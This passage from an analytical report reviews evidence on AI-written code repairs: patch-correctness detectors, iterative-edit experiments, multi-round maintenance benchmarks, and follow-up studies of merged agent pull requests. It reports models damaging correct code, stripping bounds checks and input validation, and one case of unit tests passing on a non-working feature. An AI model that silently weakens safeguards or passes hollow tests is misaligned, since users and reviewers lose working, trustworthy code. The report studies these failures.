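The paper's abstract reports that random selection "outperforms" the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, but those figures include ties. Every patch was correct for 16 of the 45 bugs, so no detector could have done better than random selection on them. On the other 29 bugs, the naturalness tool needed fewer patches than random selection on 13, the same number on 7 and more on 9.

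The counting rule also puts the detectors at a disadvantage, because it assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch a detector has kept before reaching a correct one. For one bug with 8 correct and 21 wrong patches, Invalidator kept all 21 wrong ones and received a score of 22, while random choice received 8. A detector that removed nothing would also score 22, although a developer reading its list in random order would be no worse off than without the detector.

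The evidence against these detectors is still strong. Three of the five had a worse mean than random choice at the 95% level, and all five did at the 85% level. Of the two trained detectors, LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs, and the Tian classifier did so for 29. The trial did not include PRISM or ComPass, and StarCoder-7B is a small, old model, so the trial does not show how well a current language model would judge the same patches.

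### Google's trial of abstention

A repair system can also abstain, either by withholding a doubtful patch or by not attempting a bug at all. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested both at Google with an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent made 20 attempts at each of 174 human-reported bugs. On average, 11% of attempts passed a held-out reproduction test.

Before any repair, a smaller model estimated the chance of success from the bug report, and the system skipped bugs with estimates below 50%. After a repair, the system discarded patches that broke the build or failed existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the report and the original code to generate a description of what a correct fix should do. In a second step, it evaluated the patch against that description, and the system calculated a confidence score from the probabilities the model had assigned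 to the words of its answer.

| Setting | Bugs with a patch to show | Success rate of a single patch |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 174 attempted | 11% |
| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% |
| Also require the judge's approval | 33 | 29% |
| Also require a score in the top 25% | 25 | 35% |
| Also require a score in the top 10% | 12 | 53% |

A developer would see far fewer bad patches under the strictest setting, but would see patches for only 12 bugs, and an average over 12 bugs is very uncertain. The first filter accounts for much of the loss of fixable bugs. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that only about 17 of those 47 got past the filter.

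The judge's yes-or-no answer was not very useful. It approved 64% of the patches that failed the held-out test when it did not have the written description of a correct fix, and 28% when it did. Its confidence score was more useful, because the system could rank patches by that score and show only the top ones.

"Success" here means passing a hidden test, so some of the successful patches may themselves be overfitting. In two smaller trials, people judged the patches instead. The first covered 198 crashes caused by missing values, which the agent had tried to repair during live use at Google. Code owners judged the patches, and the researchers judged any that no owner had reviewed. They accepted 38% of the patches that passed the build and existing tests, and 62% of the patches with scores in the top 10%.

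The other trial comes closest to measuring overfitting. It covered 50 bugs that automatic checkers had found, each with a reproduction test that the system could use. Only about half of the patches that passed the reproduction test were equivalent to the developers' fixes. The judge raised this share to 62%, or 65% when it read the agent's whole record instead of a written description.

The judge did not meaningfully help with data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once in an unsafe way. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that it accepted patches that stopped the race by locking too much of the program, which the company's developers would not want. Reading four patches that had passed the reproduction test turned up an acceptable one for 74% of the bugs, which was better than using the judge to choose the four.

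### Detectors for a bug nobody has fixed

Live maintenance has no reference patch, so the 72% detection rate from reference-based tests does not apply there. Wu and colleagues list possible substitutes for the reference patch: explicit contracts (written rules about what the code must do), tests derived from the requirements, checks that existing behaviour is preserved, and review by maintainers.

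Tests that a model writes from the bug report are available immediately, but filtering with them discards many patches. In an experiment cited by Wu and colleagues, 47.8% of the patches that remained after such filtering passed the benchmark's own tests, but the filter had discarded four fifths of the patches that would have passed them.

Checking that a patch preserves existing behaviour does not catch incomplete fixes, as the theory section showed, and can even favour them. Over the years 1601 to 2400, patch A changes the leap-year function's answer for one year, the proper fix for six and patch B for eight. A detector that ranks patches by smallest change would correctly rank patch B last, but would rank patch A above the proper fix.

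## Experiments in which repairs build on earlier repairs

Detectors evaluate one patch at a time. In maintenance, an accepted patch becomes part of the code that the next repair starts from, so an undetected mistake can affect later work. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models repeatedly changed code that models had already changed, and nobody reviewed the code between changes.

### Fixing the same program again and again

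Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) ran the closest test of unreviewed repair in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*. They asked a model to fix the bugs in a short program, gave it the result as a new program to fix, and repeated this for up to 100 rounds. They tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The programs were correct and incorrect C++ submissions to 20 programming-competition problems, with 40 submissions per problem and a median length of about 40 lines. A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests for its problem, 23 on average.

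In one version of the experiment, the model rewrote the whole file. In the other, it replaced a few lines to fix only the bug it identified as most important. It could also leave the program alone. In both versions, the model was given only the current code, with no bug report, test results, record of earlier rounds or description of the problem the program was supposed to solve.

The repair rate is the chance that a round turns a wrong program into a correct one, and the damage rate is the chance that it turns a correct program into a wrong one. A program can switch between correct and wrong several times, so each run contributes to both rates. The table shows the runs in which the model always chose its most likely output.

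| Model and type of edit | Runs from buggy programs: repair | Runs from buggy programs: damage | Runs from correct programs: repair | Runs from correct programs: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one bug at a time | 2.3% | 26.1% | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini, whole file | 10.1% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen, one bug at a time | 0.4% | 44.0% | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.9% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 9.9% |

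Wang-Lin and colleagues also ran every combination with some randomness in the model's output. All the rates were lower, but damage still exceeded repair each time. For whole-file edits the difference was sometimes tiny. On Gemini's runs from buggy programs, for example, the repair rate was 0.4% and the damage rate 0.5%.

The only exception among the 16 comparisons was Gemini's whole-file edits in runs that started from buggy programs. Even at those rates, a single round of edits to 1,000 programs, 900 of them already correct, would repair about 10 and damage about 66.

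In many runs, the program never reached a stable version. In one, Gemini changed the formula for the length of the domain part of an address from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Each time, it wrote an explanation criticising the formula it was about to insert. Such cycles were much more common when the model fixed one bug at a time than when it rewrote the file. Some of these cycles alternated between a version that passed the tests and one that failed, so whether the final program passed depended on when the loop stopped.

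Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracked the model's assessment of whether the code had a bug. Suppressing this pattern did not solve the problem, because the model stopped editing, which preserved every correct program but repaired none of the buggy ones.

Ordinary maintenance differs from this set-up in several ways, most of which should make it safer. A repair usually starts from a bug report, so maintainers rarely ask for a fix to working code. The report also describes some of the intended behaviour. Without that description, a model may notice that a loop runs past the end of an array, but it can't tell whether a tidy formula is the right one for the problem. Existing tests would also block some of the damaging edits. Here no tests filtered the edits between rounds, so the damage rate includes harmful edits that an ordinary test suite would catch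 and is not a rate of overfitting patches.

The experiment is a better model of an agent that is told to search a code base for bugs without a specific bug report, and whose user approves its changes without reading them. The tendency to find bugs in correct code would matter a great deal there. The rates come from two weak models and 40-line programs, so they provide little evidence of how often a current agent would do this.

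### Security flaws over ten rounds

In an earlier study, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) used a similar loop but asked for four kinds of improvement. They started with ten C and Java programs in which static analysis tools (which look for faults without running the code) and expert reviewers had found no security flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times for each kind of improvement. After every round, the researchers looked for flaws with analysis tools and by hand.

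| Request | Distinct flaws found in ten chains | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it, with no details | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 flaws at first, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three rounds. In one chain, a request for speed led GPT-4o to remove the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round. By the seventh round, the program had its own memory manager, which used memory after releasing it. In another chain, a vague request to improve some database code led GPT-4o to remove the mechanism that keeps user input separate from database commands.

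Requests for better security are the closest to repair. About 27% of the rounds that made such a request reduced the number of flaws, mostly in the first three rounds. Later rounds added subtler flaws, for example by replacing standard encryption routines with custom ones.

The paper's best-known figure, a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, appears in the abstract, but the results section doesn't give the counts behind it. The rise can't be relative to the original code, because the programs started with no known flaws. The totals in the table are more reliable, but they do not show that repetition itself caused the flaws. A program that gains features also gains code, which leaves room for more mistakes. Shukla and colleagues found that flaws increased with complexity, and they had no comparison group of human programmers making the same changes.

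In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 24 Python and Java programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, the scanner Semgrep found more flaws than in the original program in 43.7% of 96 chains. The figure was 28.6% when the model was asked to improve security. For newer models, they counted only flaws of high or critical severity, which increased in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Because this count is narrower, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement over GPT-4o is real.

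### Three reasons why a later task can fail

New tasks in a project can also fail more often as patches accumulate, for largely unrelated reasons. The leap-year function from the start can illustrate these reasons.

- **An old fault carries forward.** Suppose a project has accepted patch A, which still treats 2100 as a leap year, and an agent then writes a function that counts the days between two dates. The new code can be perfectly sound and still be a day out for any period that includes February 2100, because it calls `is_leap`.
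- **The earlier code is hard to change.** If the project has instead accepted the patch that lists all 194 leap years, and the next task is to support dates up to 2500, somebody has to extend the list. The proper fix would need no change at all.
- **The later task is harder.** Adding support for the Julian calendar would take more work than the original repair, whoever wrote it.

Only the first two result from the earlier patch. Any of them could make the success rate fall over a series of tasks, so what each experiment's results show depends on its design.

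### Regressions over twenty rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on long-term code maintenance. Each of its 100 tasks pairs two versions of a real Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents start from the older version and try to make it pass the newer version's tests. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code to meet them, and an external system then runs the tests. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.

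Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. This measure is demanding because a single regression in any round counts as failure. A model that caused a regression in 7% of rounds would get through 20 rounds without one only 23% of the time. Stronger models also finish in fewer rounds, so they have fewer chances to break something.

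The agents could read the tests but not run them, so the regression figures are worse than they would be in normal use. An agent that ran the existing tests before submitting would detect many of these regressions and could repair them.

It is much less clear whether regressions become more frequent over time. The rate rose with the number of rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but if there were no trend, chance would produce a rise in 12 or more models about a quarter of the time. For 11 models, each regression affected fewer tests in later rounds. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents meet the easy requirements first and then work on the harder ones by trial and error. That would make later rounds riskier even if every earlier patch were correct, and the experiment has no condition that could rule it out.

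### The same tasks, isolated and chained

Giving agents the same tasks both separately and in sequence removes this problem. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent group of changes such as a new feature. In the isolated condition, an agent started each milestone from the developers' code. In the chained condition, it started from the code it had produced for the earlier milestones. The best models scored above 80% on isolated milestones, but the best chained score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

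These scores combine recall, the share of the milestone's new tests that pass, with precision, which is roughly the number of tests repaired divided by the number repaired or broken. An agent that gets 8 of 10 new tests to pass scores 81% if it breaks 2 old tests and 30% if it breaks 40. The success rate, meaning the share of chained milestones in which every test passed, was far lower, at most 13.37% (Gemini 3 Pro), and most of the successes came early in the sequence.

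The drop was especially large for scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated milestones and 21.1% on chained ones. The tasks were the same in both conditions, so the gap can't be due to harder tasks. It could come from faults carried forward, code that was hard to change, or another difference between the conditions. For example, the agent worked through the chained milestones in one long session, and its software had to summarise or discard parts of the earlier work to make room, so the agent may have lacked information about earlier decisions that it needed.

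Most of the evidence points to faults carried forward from earlier milestones. Across milestones, the agents added features at a nearly constant rate, but the precision measure levelled off. Deng and colleagues followed individual tests in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, from the milestone where each test first broke until the agent repaired it or the run ended. In later milestones, a growing share of the failures were inherited from earlier milestones or came from tests that could no longer run.

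Part of the fall from 80% to 38% therefore comes from counting the same faults repeatedly. The evaluation reruns the old tests at every milestone, so a regression that the agent never repairs lowers every later score. The lower scores fairly reflect what users would experience, since the feature stays broken, but they don't mean that the agent became half as good at new work. Some of the inherited problems were also unfinished features rather than bad repairs, and a milestone that depends on a missing feature can fail even if the rest of the code is clean.

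### When new work is right and old work is still broken

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents programs to write from scratch and then extend. Its 36 problems have three to eight stages each, 196 in total. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later stages add other programming languages and searches based on code structure. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests.

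None of the 15 models got every stage of any problem right. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests, including those carried over from earlier stages, in 14.8% of stages. It passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages (55), but in 26 of those it failed at least one older test.

Those 26 stages failed directly because of earlier requirements, though the count mixes old faults the agent never repaired with regressions it had just caused. The other 141 stages failed on their own new requirements, and the reason is harder to establish. The share of stages that passed their most basic tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. But the later stages were different tasks, often with longer programs to understand, and nobody ran them on a clean, correct version of the earlier code. Unlike *SWE-Milestone*, this benchmark therefore can't separate the effect of the agent's earlier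 code from the difficulty of the task.

### Does untidy code cause the failures?

Orlanski and colleagues designed their benchmark mainly to measure how the structure of the code decays. To measure erosion, they count the independent paths through each function, a number that goes up by one with each `if` or loop. They multiply this number by the square root of the function's length to get its weight. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight that sits in functions with more than ten paths. A score near 1 means almost all the program's logic is in a few complicated functions.

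Erosion rose over the course of the problem in 77% of runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 handled each new option by adding branches to the program's main function, which grew from 38 to 240 lines in eight stages. The share of duplicated or needlessly wordy code rose in 75.5% of runs.

They also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the projects, and it rose over time in 53% of the projects. The comparison is rough, because a stage in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while the commits sampled from the projects vary widely in size. Still, the agents' code was clearly more concentrated in large functions.

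The same study contains some evidence against the idea that this decay makes later tasks fail. In a further experiment, the prompt included a list of common forms of untidy code and an instruction to avoid them.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Stages passing all tests | Stages passing the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | plain | 0.64 | 11.2% | 26.0% |
| | tidy code | 0.42 | 11.2% | 23.5% |
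| GPT-5.4 | plain | 0.51 | 10.7% | 23.5% |
| | tidy code | 0.28 | 9.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | plain | 0.49 | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| | tidy code | 0.21 | 9.2% | 24.0% |

The instruction cut erosion by a third to more than a half, but the agents did not solve more stages. This suggests that tangled code was not their main obstacle, and on this evidence rising erosion is not a good proxy for rising failure. The extra instruction may have hidden a benefit of tidier code by distracting the models from getting the details right, or the benefit may appear only after many more than eight changes. The erosion measure may also miss the properties of code that matter most to an agent.

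### The same second task on human and agent code

The most direct test of whether agent code is harder to build on is CodeThread, an experiment by Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them from a description. The agent's version had to pass all the tests that the original code passed, and still fail the tests for the task's bug fix or feature. The same model then attempted the task twice, once on the developers' original code and once on the agent's version.

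Both attempts had the same issue text and tests, so the difficulty of the second task can't explain a difference in results. The table adds up the results for the 406 tasks that qualified for all four models.

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |
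| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 points |

The resolve rate fell in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The changes ranged from a drop of 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, to a gain of 6.2 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on FeatBench. Only 16 FeatBench tasks qualified for all four models, so that gain is a single task. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

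Each model had only one attempt per condition, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance. Patel and colleagues therefore looked at the 454 cases in all their data where one attempt succeeded and the other failed. Of these, 64.3% favoured the human code, about 130 more cases than favoured the other side. Chance alone would have split them about evenly, and the difference is far too large to put down to luck.

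They then looked for features of the code that predicted which side would succeed. The usual measures of complexity and length, applied to the agent's first piece of work, did not predict this. When the agent's version checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the original, the odds that a split outcome favoured the human code were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, an agent might return an empty value when a setting is missing, where the developers' code raised an error. The tests that both versions passed didn't cover the difference.

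If the project relied on the original behaviour, such a rewrite is a regression, which looks more like a fault carried forward than like code that is hard to change. Patel and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to check how often this happened. It examined 262 cases in which only the attempt on human code had succeeded and the agent's first version differed from the original by more than style. The difference remained after the second task in 86% of them, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 54 cases (20.6%). If those judgments are right, direct carry-over explains less than half of the surplus of 130, and the rest is unexplained.

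The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the agents. The experiment excluded tasks where an agent's rewrite had already fixed the later bug, which must have removed some cases where the agent's code was better than the original. The benchmark's tests also come from developers who were extending their own code, and a model that remembers the published fix can apply it more easily to the code it was written for. These problems would exaggerate the drop. On the other hand, the experiment covers only one follow-up task, while a project goes through hundreds.

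### Adding checks between rounds

The loops in this section had weak checks or none, so the obvious remedy is to reject a change that fails its tests. Chen, Bian and colleagues tried this and several other acceptance rules with GPT-5-Nano. They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for security problems that a scanner would miss.

| Rule for accepting a change | Chains that gained hidden security problems in ten rounds |
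|---|---|
| Accept everything | 12.5% |
| Semgrep reports no new flaws | 20.8% |
| All tests pass | 22.9% |
| Both of the above | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 2.1% |

In one case, a user asked for simpler code, and the model deleted a function that validated input. Nothing failed, and the scanners Semgrep and CodeQL reported no new flaw, because the database code still had its own protection.

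Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that scanning did harm because the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. The numbers are too small to support this. With 96 chains per rule, the first and third rows correspond to 12 and 22 chains, a difference that chance could produce about 6% of the time. If each check did harm separately, it is also odd that using both returned the figure to where it started. It is safer to conclude that there was no sign of the tests helping with this kind of damage, as we would expect if none of them covered the deleted checks.

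Their own system did much better. Before each round, it lists the functions and checks that protect the program, and it then rejects any change that removes one. The list is a narrow form of specification. This restriction also reduced how much the system could do, and it completed only 77% of the requested changes.

Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, describes a far more heavily checked process running on two commercial products. Over seven weeks, agents completed more than 285 cycles of using a product, reporting what broke and repairing it, and merged at least 1,094 changes. Models that had not written a change reviewed it, an evaluator that knew nothing about the implementation tried new features, and the loop paused if quality measures fell. The strictest tests compared the result with something the agents could not fake, such as account balances after a real transaction on a copy of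 a blockchain. Roy had found that ordinary tests were not enough, since in one case 38 unit tests passed on a feature that did not work at all.

Roy reports no regressions, in sharp contrast to the results of *SWE-CI* and *SWE-Milestone*. But he built the system himself and counted only regressions that its own checks could detect. He also did not run the same loop without the extra checks, so the number of regressions they prevented is unknown.

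## Follow-up of AI-written changes merged into real projects

Roy had only his own checks to tell him whether unreviewed changes had broken anything. Public projects that merge AI-written changes provide some outside evidence, because their later history records which changes somebody had to repair. The merged changes include features and documentation as well as bug fixes, so the share that needed repair does not measure how often patches overfit.

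### Later fixes to 6,774 merged changes

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests written by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and merged into popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They compared these with 5,044 merged human pull requests from the first half of 2025.

The researchers first searched for candidate fixes, which were later pull requests that merged into the same project within 30 days, were labeled as fixes in the data set, and changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that nearly every pull request changes, such as change logs.

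A shared file is weak evidence that a later change fixed an earlier one, so the researchers checked whether each candidate repaired something the first change had introduced. Two of them labelled 50 pairs and agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the other 4,716 pairs. A researcher checked 60 of the pairs that the model had labelled genuine fixes and confirmed 54. This step removed most of the candidates. Of the 4,505 agent changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one.

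The comparison with human changes uses a shorter period that both groups cover, which leaves fewer changes.

| | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes followed for 30 days | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| With a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| With a verified fix | 3.68% (74) | 2.34% (95) |

Within the 218 projects that had both kinds of change, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Fixes are rare, so this odds ratio means an agent change was roughly 1.6 times as likely to need one. The table shows about 13 more repaired changes per 1,000 merged for agents.

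### Who wrote the fixes

The agent that wrote the change opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agent changes. People opened 27.4%, and other agents 3.0%. Among the three agents with at least 40 fixes, the share opened by the agent itself ranged from 59.2% for Codex to 95.0% for Copilot.

"The same agent" here means the same product, which may have been running a different model by then. The figure also doesn't show who noticed the fault. A user may have reported it and a developer may have asked the agent to fix it, so the figure isn't evidence that agents find their own mistakes unprompted.

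Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a similar gap by tracking individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They checked whether later commits changed or removed each added line, and why. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed or removed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. Adjusted for project and file type, the rate was 51% higher for agent-written lines (95% confidence interval 6% to 116%). The overall rate of later changes did not clearly differ between the two groups.

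In this study, people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. This result is not directly comparable with the 69.6%, which it seems to contradict, because a fix that rewrites 300 lines counts once in the first study and up to 300 times in the second. The projects and periods also differ. Tracking lines also misses repairs that only add code, such as a missing check added to an incomplete fix, because the original lines don't change.

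### Faults that nobody has found

A fault appears in these figures only if a person or a tool notices it and the project merges a repair that the researchers can link to the original change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their rates as minimums because the rates leave out slower repairs, repairs in other files and repairs made as part of other work.

The follow-up data fit both equal and unequal fault rates in the two groups. If 10% of the changes in each group were faulty, the observed rates would mean that projects found and repaired 37% of the faults in agent changes within a month, but only 23% of those in human changes. If instead 20% of agent changes and 8% of human changes were faulty, the same rates would mean that projects repaired 18% of the agent faults and 29% of the human ones.

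Faults on rare inputs are the most likely to stay hidden. Someone would probably soon report patch B's mistake about the year 2000, but patch A next fails in 2100, so a 30-day study would very likely count it as a change that needed no repair.

Comparing changes within one project removes many differences between projects, but not differences between tasks. Patel and colleagues could give a model the same task on human and agent code, but a study of past merges cannot choose the tasks. If developers give agents the easier work, the gap on equal tasks is wider than 1.62. The gap is narrower if agents mostly write new parts of a program that are still changing, where any author's code would need repairs.

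Differences in scrutiny could also bias the result in either direction. Developers who distrust agents may examine agents' merged code more closely and find more faults. Others may merge agent changes they barely understand and miss faults they would have seen in a colleague's work. The way fixes are submitted matters too, because an agent can open a separate fix within minutes, while a person might include the same correction in the next feature, where the search would miss it.

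The human group may also contain some AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and removed 1,044 pull requests written by bots or AI agents from its human group. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found agent markings on less than 1% of the work in their human group, but Codex's commits usually carry no marking.

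Finally, both groups contain only changes that a project accepted, and projects don't have to repair changes they reject. Maintainers rejected about 60% of the test-passing patches in METR's study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

### Warnings and complexity after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects instead of single changes. The researchers found 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by looking for Cursor configuration files in the repositories. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same months, so that trends affecting both groups cancel out.

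After adopting Cursor, the projects had 30% more static-analysis warnings and 42% higher code complexity than estimated for the same projects without it. Both increases lasted, but the projects produced code significantly faster only in the first two months.

The analysis tool, SonarQube, counts possible problems with reliability, security and maintainability, so a warning may be a false alarm or concern code that works but is awkward to change. Wrong code may also produce no warning. For example, a tool that doesn't check the calendar rule won't flag patch B for breaking it. A correct patch can even score worse than a wrong one on complexity, which here measures how hard the code is to follow. The correct leap-year fix counts as more complex than patch B because it combines more conditions.

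Both measures are also totals for a whole code base, so they rise as it grows. In a second model that accounted for size, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. (The paper's discussion gives this last figure as 25%, but the coefficient in its table corresponds to 9%.)

After adjusting for the number of lines changed, Xia and Miller did find that agent commits introduced 14% more security warnings than human commits, and 51% more of the most severe kind. These too are scanner warnings, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

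### How often developers' own fixes are wrong

People also write faulty fixes. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled developers' fixes for bugs discovered after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users, not counting mistakes nobody had yet run into. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise when several parts of a program run at the same time.

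Some of these mistakes came from unfamiliarity with the code. Developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, and the reviewers often didn't know the code either. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, almost half of the mistakes could cause serious harm such as crashes, corrupted data or security problems. The post also quotes an estimate by the software writer Capers Jones that about 7% of all repairs introduce a new defect, and more than 20% do in very complex and badly structured programs.

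Yin and colleagues' range is far above the 2.34% of human changes on GitHub that needed a verified fix, but the two figures measure different things. Yin and colleagues examined only bug fixes, in unusually difficult software, while the GitHub figure covers changes of every kind and stops counting after 30 days. For the same reasons, the gap between the agents' 3.68% and the 14.8% doesn't show that agents write safer fixes than kernel developers. A fair test would compare AI and human fixes for similar bugs over the same length of time, which none of these studies did.

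### How much review the changes had

Many agent changes have no record of review by a person. Duma and colleagues analysed 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not, in projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity on GitHub). They found no recorded review for 61.4%. Other agents alone reviewed 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. People must have read more than 16%, since a maintainer can read a change and approve it without leaving a comment.

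Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers a much smaller but more recent set of 230 agent pull requests that projects merged in May and June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The median Codex change merged within 11 minutes, which leaves little time for careful reading. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, and that 54.9% of the merged ones went in without further changes.

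Where Duma and colleagues could compare agent and human pull requests in the same projects, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones. But about a quarter of the comments by people on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human pull requests.

The follow-up rates therefore describe a mixture of reviewed and unreviewed code, so they can't be assumed to hold for a project with no review. Such a project would merge faults that a reviewer would have stopped, which should increase later repairs. But fewer people would read the code and notice faults, which could reduce later repairs and make a low repair rate a poor sign of quality.

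Attempts to measure the effect of review directly are inconclusive. Across all the agent changes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, those that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a single project, the pattern reversed. Among changes that touched a similar number of files, one with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably because reviewers have more to say about difficult changes, which are also more likely to be wrong.

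Xia and Miller found that agent code needed more upkeep relative to human code in projects with more unreviewed merges. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more later changes to agent-written lines, with a confidence interval from near zero to 12%. That measure includes every kind of later change, not only bug fixes, and projects that skip review may differ in other ways that affect upkeep.

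### Deployments that merge without human review

Meta's RADAR is the largest documented system that merges changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had examined 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its AI-written changes are mostly routine, such as deleting unused code, moving to a new framework or clearing automatic warnings.

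An AI-written change has to pass three checks. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code and sources without an approved record. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause a failure in a live service. Finally, a language model reads the change and accepts it only if it finds no sign of risk and is at least 8 out of 10 confident. A change that passes merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

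Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted (undid) RADAR's changes at one third the rate of other changes, and that production incidents occurred at one fiftieth the rate. Experts who examined the incidents judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

These are good results for the changes RADAR accepts, but RADAR selects changes because they look safe. In the paper's example, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then include the remaining 40%, so the flagged changes would have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest before anyone reviewed either group. The comparison therefore can't show what human review would have added, or what would happen if RADAR merged everything.

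The denominator also includes changes that RADAR examined but did not merge. If all the reverts came from the 331,720 it merged, the revert rate for those would be about half the rate for other changes, not a third. Some of the merged changes came from people or from fixed rewriting rules with no language model involved. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the incident count omits regressions that somebody repairs without declaring an incident.

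*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports another trial, in which the engineer responsible for an AI-generated change was its only human reviewer. Engineers reviewed their changes with the help of a tool and could then merge them by a faster route. Nobody attributed a defect to these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with a baseline of 0.17%. The reverts show that a change can have problems even when nobody attributes a defect to it. The rates alone don't establish a real difference from the baseline, since 0.33% could be a single revert in 300 changes.

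Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that Codex wrote all of the roughly one million lines of an internal OpenAI product in five months, over about 1,500 merged pull requests. Human review was optional, and the agents often merged their own changes after other agents had reviewed them. The team allowed few obstacles to merging, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

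Codex copied poor patterns already in the code, and at first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their standards into the repository and had agents look for violations and propose repairs. Lopopolo says the product breaks and gets fixed, but gives no count of defects. Lopopolo also says the team does not know how coherent such a code base will remain over several years.

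None of these deployments, Roy's included, reports what share of its unreviewed bug fixes later proved wrong.

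## Calculating how hidden defects build up without review

Follow-up studies can count only the faults that somebody has found, so the number still hidden in a project has to be estimated. The short calculation below shows which missing figures matter most to that estimate. It is original to this report, not a published result, and its inputs are round numbers for illustration.

### A formula for hidden defects

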